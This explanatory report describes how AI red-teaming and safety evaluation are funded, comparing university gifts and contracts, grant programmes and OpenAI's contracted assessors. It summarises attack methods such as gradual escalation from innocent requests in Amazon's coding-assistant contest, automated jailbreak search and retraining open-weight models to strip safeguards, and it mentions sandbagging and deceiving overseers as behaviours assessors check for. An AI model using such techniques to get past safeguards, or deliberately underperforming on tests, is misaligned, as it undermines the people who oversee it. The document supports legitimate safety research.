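Companies fund university research mainly through gifts and sponsored research agreements. A gift is a donation, and the company can't require work in return. Gifts like those in Microsoft's alliance normally have no end date. A sponsored research agreement is a contract in which the company pays for a stated project and receives something of value, such as data, a report or rights to an invention. The legal form determines most of what a company can ask of a lab and affects how much of the money the lab can spend.

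### How a university classifies the money

The University of Washington's *GIM 34* (2020) sets out how the university classifies outside money, so a professor can't just pick the more convenient form. The department that will benefit makes the first decision, after its staff read the award letter, the terms and any proposal. It sends gifts to the fundraising office and sponsored projects to the Office of Sponsored Programs, which handles research grants and contracts. In complex cases, senior officials from both offices decide together, and they seek further advice within the university if they can't agree. How the university classified a company's last award should not determine how it classifies the next one.

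The main difference is that a research contract entitles the company to something the general public doesn't get. A lab funded by a gift can choose to publish a paper on how to trick chatbots, because the company can read it along with everyone else, but the lab can't be required to brief the company privately. The university may still thank a donor publicly, since it counts recognition as a trivial benefit.

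Universities differ in how strictly they apply this distinction. The University of Kansas's *Differentiating Between Sponsored Projects and Gifts* lists factors, such as a statement of work or a promise of reports, any one of which generally makes an award a sponsored project. Boston University's *Gift or Sponsored Agreement?* has a similar list but joins its items with "and". Read literally, these rules could make the same award a sponsored project at Kansas and a gift at Boston University.

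### What a contract settles and a gift leaves open

Suppose a company sells an AI shopping assistant and wants to know whether strangers can trick the assistant into revealing customers' addresses. The company has $25,000 to spend at a university lab.

If the company wants a contract, the two sides first write a statement of work. It might commit the lab to making 400 attempts, in two languages, to extract addresses from the assistant and counting how many succeed. The University of Utah's *Funding Determination* explains that such a statement obliges both the university and the lead researcher to follow a specific line of inquiry. If the lab notices in the first week that the assistant also places orders nobody asked for, it must still complete all 400 attempts. With a gift, it could stop testing for address leaks and study the unrequested orders instead.

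The contract also needs a period of performance, say from January to June, so that everyone knows when the results are due and which costs it covers. A gift has no project end date because the lab has not promised a project. In practice, the gift ends when the lab has spent the money. The University of Washington does not let donors set a time limit, though they may say roughly when they expect the lab to use the money. According to the University at Buffalo's *Distinguishing between gifts and sponsored activities*, a gift may come with an intended time frame but usually has no start or stop dates.

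Reporting requirements are a less reliable way to tell a gift from a contract. Only a contract can tie each payment to a technical report, but a donor to the University of Washington may ask for a summary of how its money was spent and what it achieved. Buffalo also accepts gifts whose terms require progress reports, which it treats as good stewardship rather than a contractual duty. A lab whose gift has no deliverables may therefore still have to report to the donor every year.

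If the lab writes software to automate its attacks, a research contract will specify who owns the software and who may use it. With a gift, the University of Washington keeps ownership, although it may agree with the donor to release the software as open source.

The right to publish differs less than one might expect. According to the University of Washington's *Is it a Service, Sponsored Program, or a Gift?*, publication is expected from sponsored research too. A contract may let the company read a paper first, or ask for a delay. A donor may request copies of papers but can't restrict them. (The same guide describes a third form, the service contract, for work such as running a standard test for a paying customer. It mainly benefits the customer and doesn't usually lead to a publication.)

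Gifts and research contracts can differ in what happens to unspent money, such as when the student running the attacks takes a job elsewhere. Boston University treats a requirement to return unspent funds as one sign of a sponsored agreement. A gift is normally irrevocable, and the University of Washington won't accept one that the donor can reclaim because a researcher left or the project failed.

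An unrestricted gift does not remove the lab's other obligations. Researchers who use a gift to interview people about their chatbots still need approval from an ethics board and must still disclose significant financial interests.

### Degrees of "unrestricted"

Strictly speaking, an unrestricted gift is one that the university may use for any purpose. A gift reserved for a particular purpose, such as AI safety research, is restricted, but it is still a gift. Companies also use "unrestricted" for competitive awards that require a proposal and a budget and carry some expectations.

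The Microsoft call mentioned earlier, which required a budget but awarded the money as an unrestricted gift, was one of these competitions. Microsoft (2021) offered up to $150,000 in total for one or more university projects on using AI against phishing. Amazon and Google have larger academic programmes covering many fields. Amazon's recent terms appear in its *Think Big call for proposals* (2025), which invited speculative research from any scientific discipline. Google's appear in its *Application Companion* (2026), a guide for applicants.

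| | Microsoft, 2021 | Amazon, autumn 2025 | Google, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of award | Gift | One-time gift | Gift or not, depending on the topic |
| Proposal | Work plan with milestones, over 12 to 18 months | Includes possible applications to Amazon | Includes expected results and plans for sharing them |
| Budget | Table showing how the lab will use the money | List of costs, without overhead | Budget details in a separate part of the application form |
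| Reports | Monthly or quarterly calls and a final report | Updates expected, by survey or report | No legal duty if the award is a gift |
| Publication | Copy to Microsoft beforehand, with a possible delay | Recipients inform Amazon | No legal duty if the award is a gift |

In answer to applicants' questions, Microsoft said that winners would decide how to spend the gift "to achieve the research goals in the proposal". But the conditions of the call required winners to write a final report, delete any confidential Microsoft information from their papers, and tell Microsoft about any security flaw they found in its products. Microsoft could also ask them to delay publication while it filed for protection of any intellectual property.

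These conditions look much like a contract. The University of Washington's rules, already in force at the time, don't allow a gift to restrict the publication of results or require a deliverable. A grants office there could reasonably have told Microsoft to drop some conditions or sign a sponsored research agreement. But the call also required researchers to make new data and intellectual property public, so not all the conditions were in Microsoft's interest. Microsoft has published no comparable conditions for the gifts in its External Red Team Alliance, so those gifts appear less restricted than the 2021 awards.

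Amazon prefers to set expectations for the researchers it funds rather than impose duties on them. In an older FAQ for applicants, it said it would assign each funded project an employee as a contact, and it encouraged researchers to talk to that person regularly. It took no rights in the results and gave recipients no access to non-public data. Awards in the 2025 call could include up to $100,000 in cash, plus cloud-computing credits averaging up to $70,000.

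A professor who ignored the Amazon contact probably wouldn't breach any legal duty, but she might worry about her next application, because Amazon doesn't extend awards and a lab that wants more money has to compete again. Proposals also influence research before anyone pays for it, because a team that has spent a month planning a project for Amazon will probably carry it out, even if the gift leaves it free to do something else.

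Universities can also handle the same award differently. The University of Washington's *Amazon Research Awards* (2026) says that the university accepts these awards through its gift office and that professors must not sign the gift letter themselves. The University at Albany's *Amazon Science* also describes the awards as unrestricted gifts, but sends applicants to the sponsored research office. These details matter to professional AI red-teamers because Amazon's spring 2026 calls included two on security.

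Google separates its gifts from its other awards more clearly. When an award is an unrestricted gift, the applicant's plan for sharing data and code is only a statement of intentions. An award that requires a particular product or method is usually not a gift, and it commits researchers more firmly to sharing their work, because they must make their software and models open source unless a separate agreement says otherwise.

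Google judges proposals for either kind of award partly on how well they fit its current research interests. In 2026 those interests were in quantum computing, so this call was of little use to an AI safety lab.

A university can also take on legal duties just by applying. Google's application terms require applicants to settle disputes by arbitration and give up legal claims over their application materials. Applicants must also cover certain legal costs Google might incur, though public universities need to do so only as far as their own policies permit. Such terms are sometimes negotiable. In 2026 Jeff Warner, who directs sponsored projects at the University of California, Irvine, told colleagues that Google had changed its terms for a different call, on AI for science, to meet some of the university's concerns. Until then, the university had not let its researchers apply.

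### How much of $25,000 reaches the lab

Research has costs that no single project causes, including electricity, IT, administration and the wear on buildings. A university recovers some of them by adding overhead to a sponsored project's direct costs, such as salaries and travel. The University of Washington's rate is 55.5% for most research on its main campus, according to its *Institutional Facts and Rates*.

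That doesn't mean the university takes 55.5% of the award. The rate applies to the direct costs, so if the lab spends D dollars on research, the company pays D × 1.555. A contract with a fixed total of $25,000 therefore leaves

D = 25,000 / 1.555 ≈ $16,077

for research. The other $8,923, or about 36% of the total, is overhead.

The University of Washington's *APS 36.2* (2018) sets a 5% fee on most donations between $1,000 and $5 million that the university intends to spend instead of invest. The university deducts the fee from the gift, so a $25,000 gift leaves the lab with $23,750. That is $7,673, or almost 50%, more than the lab would have had under the contract.

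Other institutions charge different overhead rates. Irvine insisted on its full 57% for the Google call because Google is a for-profit company. Brandeis University's *Gift Overhead Assessment* sets the charge on gifts at 20%. Some funders cap overhead. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026), a philanthropic call for AI safety projects, limits it to 10% of the total award. The table applies each rate to $25,000.

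| Terms | Left for research |
|---|---|
| Contract with 57% overhead (Irvine) | $15,924 |
| Contract with 55.5% overhead (Washington) | $16,077 |
| Gift with a 20% charge (Brandeis) | About $20,000 |
| Project grant with overhead capped at 10% of the total | $22,500 |
| Gift with a 5% fee (Washington) | $23,750 |

The capped project grant leaves the lab more than the Brandeis gift does, so a gift isn't always the better deal. Companies and universities can also disagree about these charges. Amazon doesn't want administrative overhead in a proposed budget, while the University of Washington reminds its faculty to include the gift fee.

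### What the money buys

Much of a lab's money goes to doctoral students. The University of Washington's *2025 26 variable TA salary schedule* lists $4,000 a month for an advanced doctoral student in computer science working half-time, which is 20 hours a week and the normal appointment. That rate is for teaching assistants, but the hourly summer rate for research assistants in the university's *2025 26 GRSA salary schedule* works out to the same amount.

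The latest benefit rate for graduate appointments is 31.7%, which adds $1,268 a month. The University of Washington's *Information About Salary Schedules and Administration* explains that the university generally charges tuition to whatever source pays the salary. A reasonable estimate of that cost is $1,926 a month, the extra amount the university pays students who don't qualify for free tuition to make up for it. In total, the student costs the lab $7,194 a month.

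At that price the gift pays for 3.3 months. The contract pays for about 2.5 months, slightly more than the earlier figures imply, because the University of Washington's *Indirect Cost Rates* exempts tuition from overhead. A month under the contract costs

5,268 × 1.555 + 1,926 ≈ $10,118.

The gift covers one student for a three-month academic quarter, with about $2,200 to spare, while the contract falls about $5,400 short. If somebody else pays the tuition, the gift lasts 4.5 months and the contract about three. Salaries elsewhere are broadly similar. The University of California's *Table 22 Student Titles Graduate Student Researcher* lists half-time pay of $3,174 to $4,480 a month from October 2026.

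The lab might prefer to spend the money on running AI models. In the live hacking contest study mentioned earlier, the best AI set-up cost $96.32 to run. At that price, the gift would buy 246 runs and the contract 166, assuming model usage carries full overhead. A run of a different test could cost far more or less, but $25,000 still buys a useful number of experiments if someone already on the payroll has time to design them and read the results.

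Microsoft's 2021 call let applicants ask for free credits on Azure, its cloud service, without counting them towards the $150,000 limit. A lab with enough credits could spend nearly all of the cash award on people.

### Whether a gift or a contract is better

Gifts suit research whose results nobody can predict. A lab looking for new kinds of failure may not know in January what it will want to test in March, and a statement of work written in January can make it harder to change plans. A gift also lets the lab publish an embarrassing result about the company's product without first showing the company a draft. It doesn't remove funding bias, though, because the lab may still hesitate to publish for fear of losing future money.

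Gifts are also more practical for small awards. Lawyers may need nearly as much time to negotiate ownership, liability and publication terms for a $25,000 contract as for a $500,000 one. It makes little sense to spend several thousand dollars of staff time on a contract that leaves $16,077 for research.

But a gift gives the company no right to a test of its product. If the company behind the shopping assistant needs to know by June whether the product leaks addresses, it should pay for a contract. A contract with public terms also lets outsiders check whether the lab did what it promised.

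Contracts have advantages for researchers as well. Researchers may have to accept confidentiality and liability obligations to test an unreleased model, and the University of Washington doesn't allow a gift to impose contractual liability on it. A contract can state these obligations precisely while protecting the right to publish. It can also promise funding for several years, which helps a professor who wants to hire someone.

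A single small gift won't support a team. One doctoral student at the University of Washington costs about $86,000 a year on the figures above, which is more than three gifts of $25,000. Amazon's older guidance sets a more realistic amount, with cash awards that should generally support one or two students, or a postdoctoral researcher, for a year, after which the lab has to find new money.

Overhead charges are more justified than researchers sometimes suggest. A student paid from a gift uses the same building and electricity as one paid from a contract. If the gift fee doesn't cover those costs, the university has to pay them from other income, in effect subsidising research that the company chose to support. A contract at the full overhead rate makes the company pay more of the work's cost.

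For awards as small as the known ones in Microsoft's alliance, a gift still seems the better choice, as long as nobody treats it as payment for testing. The University of Washington also allows one funder to provide a gift and a sponsored project at the same time, and reviews them separately. Microsoft could leave Emily Tseng's gift as it is and, if she agreed, pay her lab under a contract to test a particular version of Copilot before its release.

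## Grants and pooled funds for defined projects

A lab that needs more than a small gift, but doesn't want to test one company's product under contract, can apply for a project grant. It writes a proposal, reviewers compare it with others, and the winners get money for the work they proposed. Project grants are usually larger than gifts, but they require the lab to commit to a plan. A company that funds such grants can run its own competition and choose the winners, or leave the choice to a fund it shares with other donors.

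### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. According to the Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023), the fund began with more than $10 million from the four companies, the McGovern and Packard foundations, Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn.

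The companies had Meridian, a non-profit, run the fund. An advisory committee of people from AI companies, outside experts and experienced grant-makers was to support Meridian, so the donors could give advice but apparently did not make the final decisions.

The AI Safety Fund made its first grants in April 2024. It approached researchers directly instead of holding an open competition, and paid them to develop new ways of evaluating advanced models, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The fund pays only for research on model versions already in use, so its grantees can find dangers that a developer missed, but not before the release.

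Anyone eligible could apply for the next round. The AI Safety Fund's request for proposals on cybersecurity, *RFP* (2024), and a companion *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity offered $350,000 to $600,000 per project for up to a year's work. A third *RFP* (2024), on AI agents and the labelling of AI-generated media, had a limit of $500,000. The cybersecurity call asked for work such as "uplift studies", which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model.

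The fund's evaluators judged proposals on criteria including likely impact, feasibility, relevance and the team's record. They expected researchers to release their work under open licences unless that would be dangerous. In all three calls, the fund also promised that critical views about the donors would not rule out a proposal.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, names 11 winners from more than 100 proposals. Together they had received more than $5 million. The average grant was at least $455,000, which is about the highest estimate for all 18 of Microsoft's alliance gifts combined. Judging by their titles, seven of the projects are mainly evaluations. For instance, Morgan State University is comparing how people perform in cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools, and the British company Faculty AI is automating red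 teaming for biological risks. The other four projects concern monitoring, detection, oversight and how groups of AI agents regulate one another.

By then the fund had lost its administrator, Meridian, which announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum took over the management itself. Applicants had submitted their proposals by the end of January 2025, so either Meridian or the Forum could have chosen the winners. Nothing suggests that the Forum favoured anyone, but the calls for proposals described the fund as independent of its funders, and that is harder to maintain now that the donors' own industry body holds the money.

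The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks", but has not said how much is left. If the fund raised little more than $10 million, the remainder is probably less than $5 million, because the fund also paid for the first round and administration.

### The Alignment Project

UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, runs a larger fund called the Alignment Project. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the fund in July 2025 with over £15 million from public bodies, philanthropists and companies, including Anthropic. Amazon's cloud business offered up to £5 million in computing credits. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI contributed £5.6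 million of this, and Microsoft also joined.

UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, about one in eight, and funded 60 of those. The grant recipients came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed one week between the first deadline and the shortlist. If the institute kept to that schedule, its staff assessed more than 110 applications a day. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to complete a full proposal with a "research sponsor", and UK AISI's team helped them improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board judged the full proposals. The institute could therefore influence projects before anyone approved them, which might improve the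 research but also bring it closer to what the institute already believes.

OpenAI had less opportunity to influence the choice of projects. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company said its money would not affect the selection process and would only let the fund support more vetted projects. This is credible, because experts had already reviewed a large pool of proposals when OpenAI announced its contribution. At the average grant of £450,000, its £5.6 million pays for about 12 projects. A more serious worry is that UK AISI, which also tests OpenAI's models, might hesitate to upset a company that pays for a fifth of its grant programme.

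Yoshua Bengio sits on the fund's scientific advisory board, and LawZero, the non-profit he founded, is among the winners. UK AISI credits the selection to the reviewers and the moderation board, so the advisory board may have had no part in it, but it is unclear from the grant announcement whether any adviser stepped aside.

Little of the £27 million seems to pay for evaluations. In *Our priority research areas*, UK AISI asks for ways to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions, or to design systems that don't attempt them. It illustrates the range of winning projects with three examples, none of which tests a model that people use today. LawZero is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules, incentives and selective forgetting could shape an AI's behaviour. Two Stanford researchers are trying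 to make the outcome of training easier to predict. Work like this could make future models safer, but it won't show whether the next release of Copilot or ChatGPT is safe. Some of the 60 projects may be evaluations, but the AI Safety Fund is the more important of the two funds for people who test models.

When UK AISI announced the winners, it said that a second round would open in the summer of 2026. By August it had dropped this plan. On the programme's website, *The Alignment Project*, it said that applications were closed and that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

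### Grants from Thinking Machines and Anthropic

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI developer, set up a much smaller programme after it released its Inkling models with open weights. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (24 August 2026), it offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for retraining models. Its suggested topics included how much harm an open-weight model could do after a determined attacker retrains it, and whether training can improve a model's defensive skills without making it better at attacks.

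Thinking Machines Lab asked applicants for its *Safety Research Grants* to submit only a one-page summary and the team's CVs by 25 September, and promised a review within a week. It would then work with the winners for up to six months, with scheduled check-ins. It judged proposed evaluations partly on whether their scores would measure what the researchers claimed, a sensible criterion that many funders omit.

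Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) give the company sole discretion over who wins a grant and a permanent licence to use the winners' work, including to train its own models. Researchers need the company's written approval before they publish anything that uses its materials or mentions it. A researcher who found that an hour of retraining removes the safeguards from Inkling, the company's model, would therefore probably need its permission to say so publicly. A separate agreement with a university could override this clause, and the company might never refuse anyone. Even so, a favourable paper is less convincing when the company could have blocked a critical one.

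Researchers also can't use the credits to pay a student. If their university charges overhead, they must get it waived, find the money elsewhere or turn down the grant.

In July 2024, Anthropic published *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations*, which invited outsiders to propose tests that Anthropic would pay them to build. The company gave priority to tests for its AI Safety Levels, the thresholds at which its policy requires stronger protections. It also wanted tens of thousands of new science questions and tasks that would challenge graduate students, and trials with thousands of participants to measure how much a model helps them.

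In the call, Anthropic recommends writing one to five questions, running a model on them and reading the transcripts before writing more, because authors often discover that a test is too easy or measures the wrong thing. Anthropic also admits that models' high scores on a safety test have usually not been enough to worry experts.

Anthropic did not set fixed funding amounts. Its own team reviewed proposals as they arrived and offered successful applicants contact with its red team and other specialists. This help can prevent a lot of wasted work, but it also means that Anthropic's staff could shape the tests later used to evaluate its models.

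Anthropic does not appear to have published a list of awards from the call, so outsiders can't tell how many tests it paid for or whether any of them revealed a danger. The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding for AI model risk and capability evaluation tools* said at the time that it wasn't clear how the company would share what it learned with the rest of the industry, a criticism that was still fair more than two years later.

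### Amazon's Nova AI Challenge

Amazon funds university teams and then has them compete for prizes. In the first Amazon Nova AI Challenge, which began in January 2025, five teams built automated attackers and five built protected versions of an AI coding assistant. Each team received $250,000 in sponsorship and cloud credits, according to Amazon's *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI*. The best attacking and defending teams each won another $250,000, and the two runners-up won $100,000 each, bringing total funding and prizes to $3.2 million.

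*Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes tournaments in which every attacker faced every defender in 200 conversations, for a total of 5,000 per tournament. Each conversation had up to five prompts and five replies. The attacker won if the assistant wrote Python code with a security flaw or helped with a cyberattack. Software looked for the flaws, and if it found none, three security experts voted on whether the assistant had helped with an attack.

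Amazon reduced an attacking team's score if its successful attacks resembled one another, and a defending team's score if its assistant became less useful, so that teams could not win by repeating one trick or refusing every request.

To spare the experts from checking every line of code, the organisers counted any code written in reply to a malicious request as a successful attack, so some of the attackers' wins may have involved harmless code. The contest also covered only English prompts and Python code, so it couldn't find flaws specific to prompts in other languages, such as Yoruba.

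Purdue University won among the attackers, and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign won among the defenders. The winning attackers started with innocent requests and gradually introduced the malicious purpose, which Amazon found far more effective than a single hostile prompt. The best defenders trained their assistants to reason about whether a request was safe before answering, while keeping them useful for ordinary programming.

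These lessons about method are useful, but the contest did not test Amazon's products. All the defenders started from a small model Amazon had built specially, so that attackers could not study a public copy. Xiangyu Zhang, who advised the Purdue team, said the access "mirrored real-world stakes" and was better than academics usually get. Even so, an attack that worked on a student team's version of this model might fail on the assistant Amazon sells.

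Amazon repeated the contest with AI agents that write software. Its *Call for Proposals* offered the same sponsorship and prizes for a competition from December 2025 to October 2026. Amazon's scientists and security experts chose the teams, including one from Penn State. The university's *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge* quotes a student who hopes the attacking systems will become practical tools for testing the security of real software.

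### Money, control and access

The five programmes differ most in who chooses the winners and what the funder can do afterwards.

| Programme | Award | Duration | Who chooses | What researchers owe | Donors' main influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, open round | Up to $600,000 | Up to a year | The fund's evaluators | The proposed research, usually released openly | Advisory seats, and now management through the Forum |
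| Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million | Set in each project's plan | Expert reviewers and a moderation board | The proposed research | Little over the choice of projects |
| Thinking Machines | Up to $50,000 in credits | Up to six months | The company | The proposed research and check-ins | Selection and approval of some publications |
| Anthropic's call | No fixed sum | No fixed period | The company | An evaluation or a tool for building one | Priorities, selection and advice on design |
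| Amazon's first challenge | $250,000, plus prizes | About six months | The company | A competing system and a paper | Selection, rules, model and scoring |

The AI Safety Fund has the best terms of the five for a researcher who expects their findings to embarrass a developer. It pays enough to employ people for a year, no single donor controls it, and it has promised in writing to tolerate criticism. The Alignment Project is at least as well protected from its company donors, but it mostly seeks a different kind of research.

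A shared fund can't order its donors to open their systems, whereas a company that runs its own programme can provide engineers, computing power and a model to work on, as Amazon did. None of the five programmes guarantees applicants an unreleased commercial model to test, so a company that wants outsiders to examine one before its release has to arrange that separately.

### From grant to published test

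Amazon's sponsorship led both the company and the teams to publish papers about the contest. Rohit Prasad, then head of Amazon's work on artificial general intelligence, said that the teams' strategies would "directly inform" how the company builds its models, but Amazon's announcement did not name a product that had changed.

The AI Safety Fund's grants are harder to trace. The fund supported FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, to measure the "safety-adversary gap" in language models. In July 2025, four of the group's researchers published a tool for a very similar purpose. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found that the difference in dangerous capability between open-weight models with and without their safeguards grew with model size. The link between the grant and the tool is inferred from their closely matching subjects, and it isn't clear that any developer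 has used the tool.

The fund paid SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to evaluate whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) later described a set of such tasks, including designing pieces of DNA and writing code for a laboratory robot. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tested their models on these tasks and reported the results in system cards.

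The paper's acknowledgements do not name the fund, so here too the link to the grant rests on the organisation and the subject. SecureBio may also have built some of the tasks with other money, because the developers were already using them in 2025, the year the fund chose its winners.

Liu and colleagues tested eight models, and each scored higher than the median human expert on every task for which it gave any answers. In three laboratory trials, a robot running code written by an older OpenAI model assembled DNA correctly every time. The experts had at most five hours per task and seem to have used nearly all of it, spending 175 hours on about 36 attempts, or 4.9 hours each. Some would probably have done better with a second day, so the human scores may be somewhat low.

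In one task, the models had to disguise DNA sequences so that they would pass the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Three of the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI refused every time, so outside evaluators have no measurement of their ability to do it. The developers can run the same task on a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer every request. A grant can pay for a good test, but the developer still decides who can run it on a helpful-only model.

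## Paid expert networks and contracted assessors

A developer that wants outsiders to test a model before release usually pays them. It can hire individual experts for a few hours at a time or contract an organisation that specialises in testing. OpenAI has done both for several years. It has also published extracts from its contracts and a list of advice it turned down, so outsiders can examine its arrangements more closely than those of most other developers.

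### A testing campaign from start to finish

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* describes how the company runs a red-teaming campaign. Staff decide what they are worried about before any outsider sees the model. Ideally, each topic comes with a hypothesis about "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what", which helps them decide whom to hire. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's potential to act on its own or seek power. For DALL·E 3, an image generator, it was more interested in expertise in misinformation and biased images.

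Staff then choose which version of the model the testers will use. Testing an early version without safeguards gives an idea of what the model can do while there is still time to change its training. But engineers may have to build such a version specially, and it can be clumsy to use, so testers may underestimate the finished model. Once the model has learned to refuse requests, testers can attack the refusals, and once the company has added filters, they can attack those too. Only the released product has every protection, including monitoring and account bans, but by then the public is using it too.

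OpenAI often lets testers explore freely when it is looking for unknown risks. For more structured tests, it may specify the topics, the kind of attacker to imagine and the form of the results. The choice between open and narrow instructions matters, given how much their wording changed the success of attacks in the experiment by Feffer and colleagues.

The interface also affects what testers try. A tester with API access can write a script that sends thousands of prompts, while one using the ordinary ChatGPT screen is more likely to behave like a customer. OpenAI has also used a screen that shows several answers to the same prompt side by side, with questions for the tester to fill in.

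Testers typically submit each prompt and answer, or the whole conversation, with a subject category and a severity rating. They may also explain the rating, and the explanation can be the most useful part, because an employee who isn't a chemist may not be able to tell which sentence in a long answer alarmed the chemist.

Staff then decide whether each example breaks a company policy, though sometimes no policy covers it. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can speak, found that it occasionally imitated the user's voice when answering. This could help a fraudster, and users also didn't expect it from an assistant with a fixed voice. OpenAI used the testers' data to build a safeguard and a test that detects when the model departs from its assigned voice.

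OpenAI turned a handful of findings about DALL·E 3 into a repeatable test. Testers had got past the model's protections against sexual images and found gaps concerning misinformation and self-harm. OpenAI used some of their prompts as seeds and had GPT-4 write more like them. ChatGPT's language model writes the requests that DALL·E 3 turns into pictures, so OpenAI also used GPT-4 to check that this model either refused the bad prompts or rewrote them enough to make them acceptable. OpenAI could then run the test on later versions with little extra effort. The extra prompts probably resembled the originals, so this kind of test is better at checking for known problems than at finding new ones.

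OpenAI acknowledges that red-teaming campaigns are expensive and can harm the testers, who may spend hours thinking like abusers and reading what the model produces. It recommends mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. Testers may also gain an unfair advantage in their own research or business by seeing a model before their competitors do.

### OpenAI's Red Teaming Network

Before OpenAI set up the Red Teaming Network, it selected outside experts separately for each major release. According to OpenAI's open call of September 2023, members are paid for their time on testing projects, but the call did not give a rate. Each member agrees with the company on how much time to contribute, which could be as little as five to ten hours a year. OpenAI chooses people for each project, so a member can't expect to test every new model.

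The call listed 26 fields, including chemistry, child safety, finance and linguistics. Applicants needed expertise in a relevant field but did not need experience with AI. OpenAI also looked for people who spoke more than one language, came from varied places and backgrounds, cared about AI safety and had no conflicts of interest. The last condition is hard to apply strictly. A specialist in AI persuasion, for example, may be a good tester because she is writing papers about it, but early access could help her with the next one.

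Members work under non-disclosure agreements, and some projects may stay confidential indefinitely. Members can still publish their other research, but if they find a serious flaw in an unreleased model, they have no guarantee that they will ever be able to write about it themselves. OpenAI has often published such findings in its own system cards and blog posts.

Applications closed on 1 December 2023, and the call is still marked closed. OpenAI continued to use the network and named it as part of its testing in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025).

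### From GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had one of the largest external red-teaming campaigns that OpenAI has described. More than 100 external testers, who together spoke 45 languages and represented 29 countries, had access to versions of the model at different stages of training and safety mitigation over several months before the release.

These figures describe who took part and give little indication of how well the model did. OpenAI published results that are easier to interpret, from specialist firms, for GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the red-teaming firm Gray Swan tested the model with 1,810 selected prompt injections. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

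A second firm, Irregular, measured how well Astra could carry out cyberattacks. Its published account, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives the same main result as OpenAI's system card: Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real systems, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Readers can therefore check at least this result in OpenAI's summary against the assessor's own account.

People still search for jailbreaks, but they now work alongside a great deal of automation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions both internal and external jailbreak testing of Astra. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used human experts and external testers, and also used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

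### Three kinds of contracted assessment

In November 2025, OpenAI divided its work with third-party assessors into independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and probing by subject experts.

In an independent evaluation, the assessor uses its own methods to judge what a model can do. Assessors of GPT-5 examined, among other things, whether it could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems. OpenAI gave them early versions of the model and some internal test results. Those working on biology and cybersecurity could test the model with and without safeguards. Several organisations could also read the model's reasoning, which helps detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

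A review of methods is less direct. The developer runs the experiment, and the assessor looks for weaknesses in its design and evidence.

In expert probing, specialists try a model on tasks from their own field and answer a survey. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked a panel of experts to devise biological scenarios and work through them from start to finish with a helpful-only model. The experts then scored how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI treats this as separate from red teaming because the experts judge the model's usefulness instead of attacking its safeguards.

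The experts' estimates for novices are the weaker part of this exercise. Someone who has worked in a laboratory for 20 years may fill in a missing step without noticing and conclude that the instructions were complete. A trial with real novices would be more reliable but slower, and for some biological tasks it would be too dangerous.

### The review of gpt-oss

The best-documented review of methods is the August 2025 review for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, because both OpenAI and one of the reviewers published accounts of it. OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to reach "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity, the level at which OpenAI's rules require strong safeguards before release.

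OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains how the company imitated such a user. It first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. It then trained one version on biological data and web browsing, and another on hacking challenges. The reviewers were SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. They received a draft of the research paper, details of the training data, and test results from an older model that OpenAI had retrained in the same way. They also had one hour to question the paper's authors.

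OpenAI limited what the assessors could recommend. According to METR (2025), a recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk and either add a test or help bring out the model's dangerous abilities. OpenAI also had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea.

Much of METR's advice concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which a model must find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's o3, a stronger model, had beaten the experts on the other three biology tests but fallen short on this one. ProtocolQA therefore seemed most likely to determine whether a model counted as "High", and METR asked for further checks on it.

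In response, OpenAI fixed problems in an earlier version of the test, which had overestimated the models' performance, and reran all the models. It added training data made up of biological procedures in which o3 had planted errors, for the retrained model to practise on. It also built a new test from 52 procedures that experts had used in their own laboratories and that weren't available online. Every model scored below the new test's threshold of 36.4%, which was the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with doctorates.

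The two published accounts count the recommendations differently.

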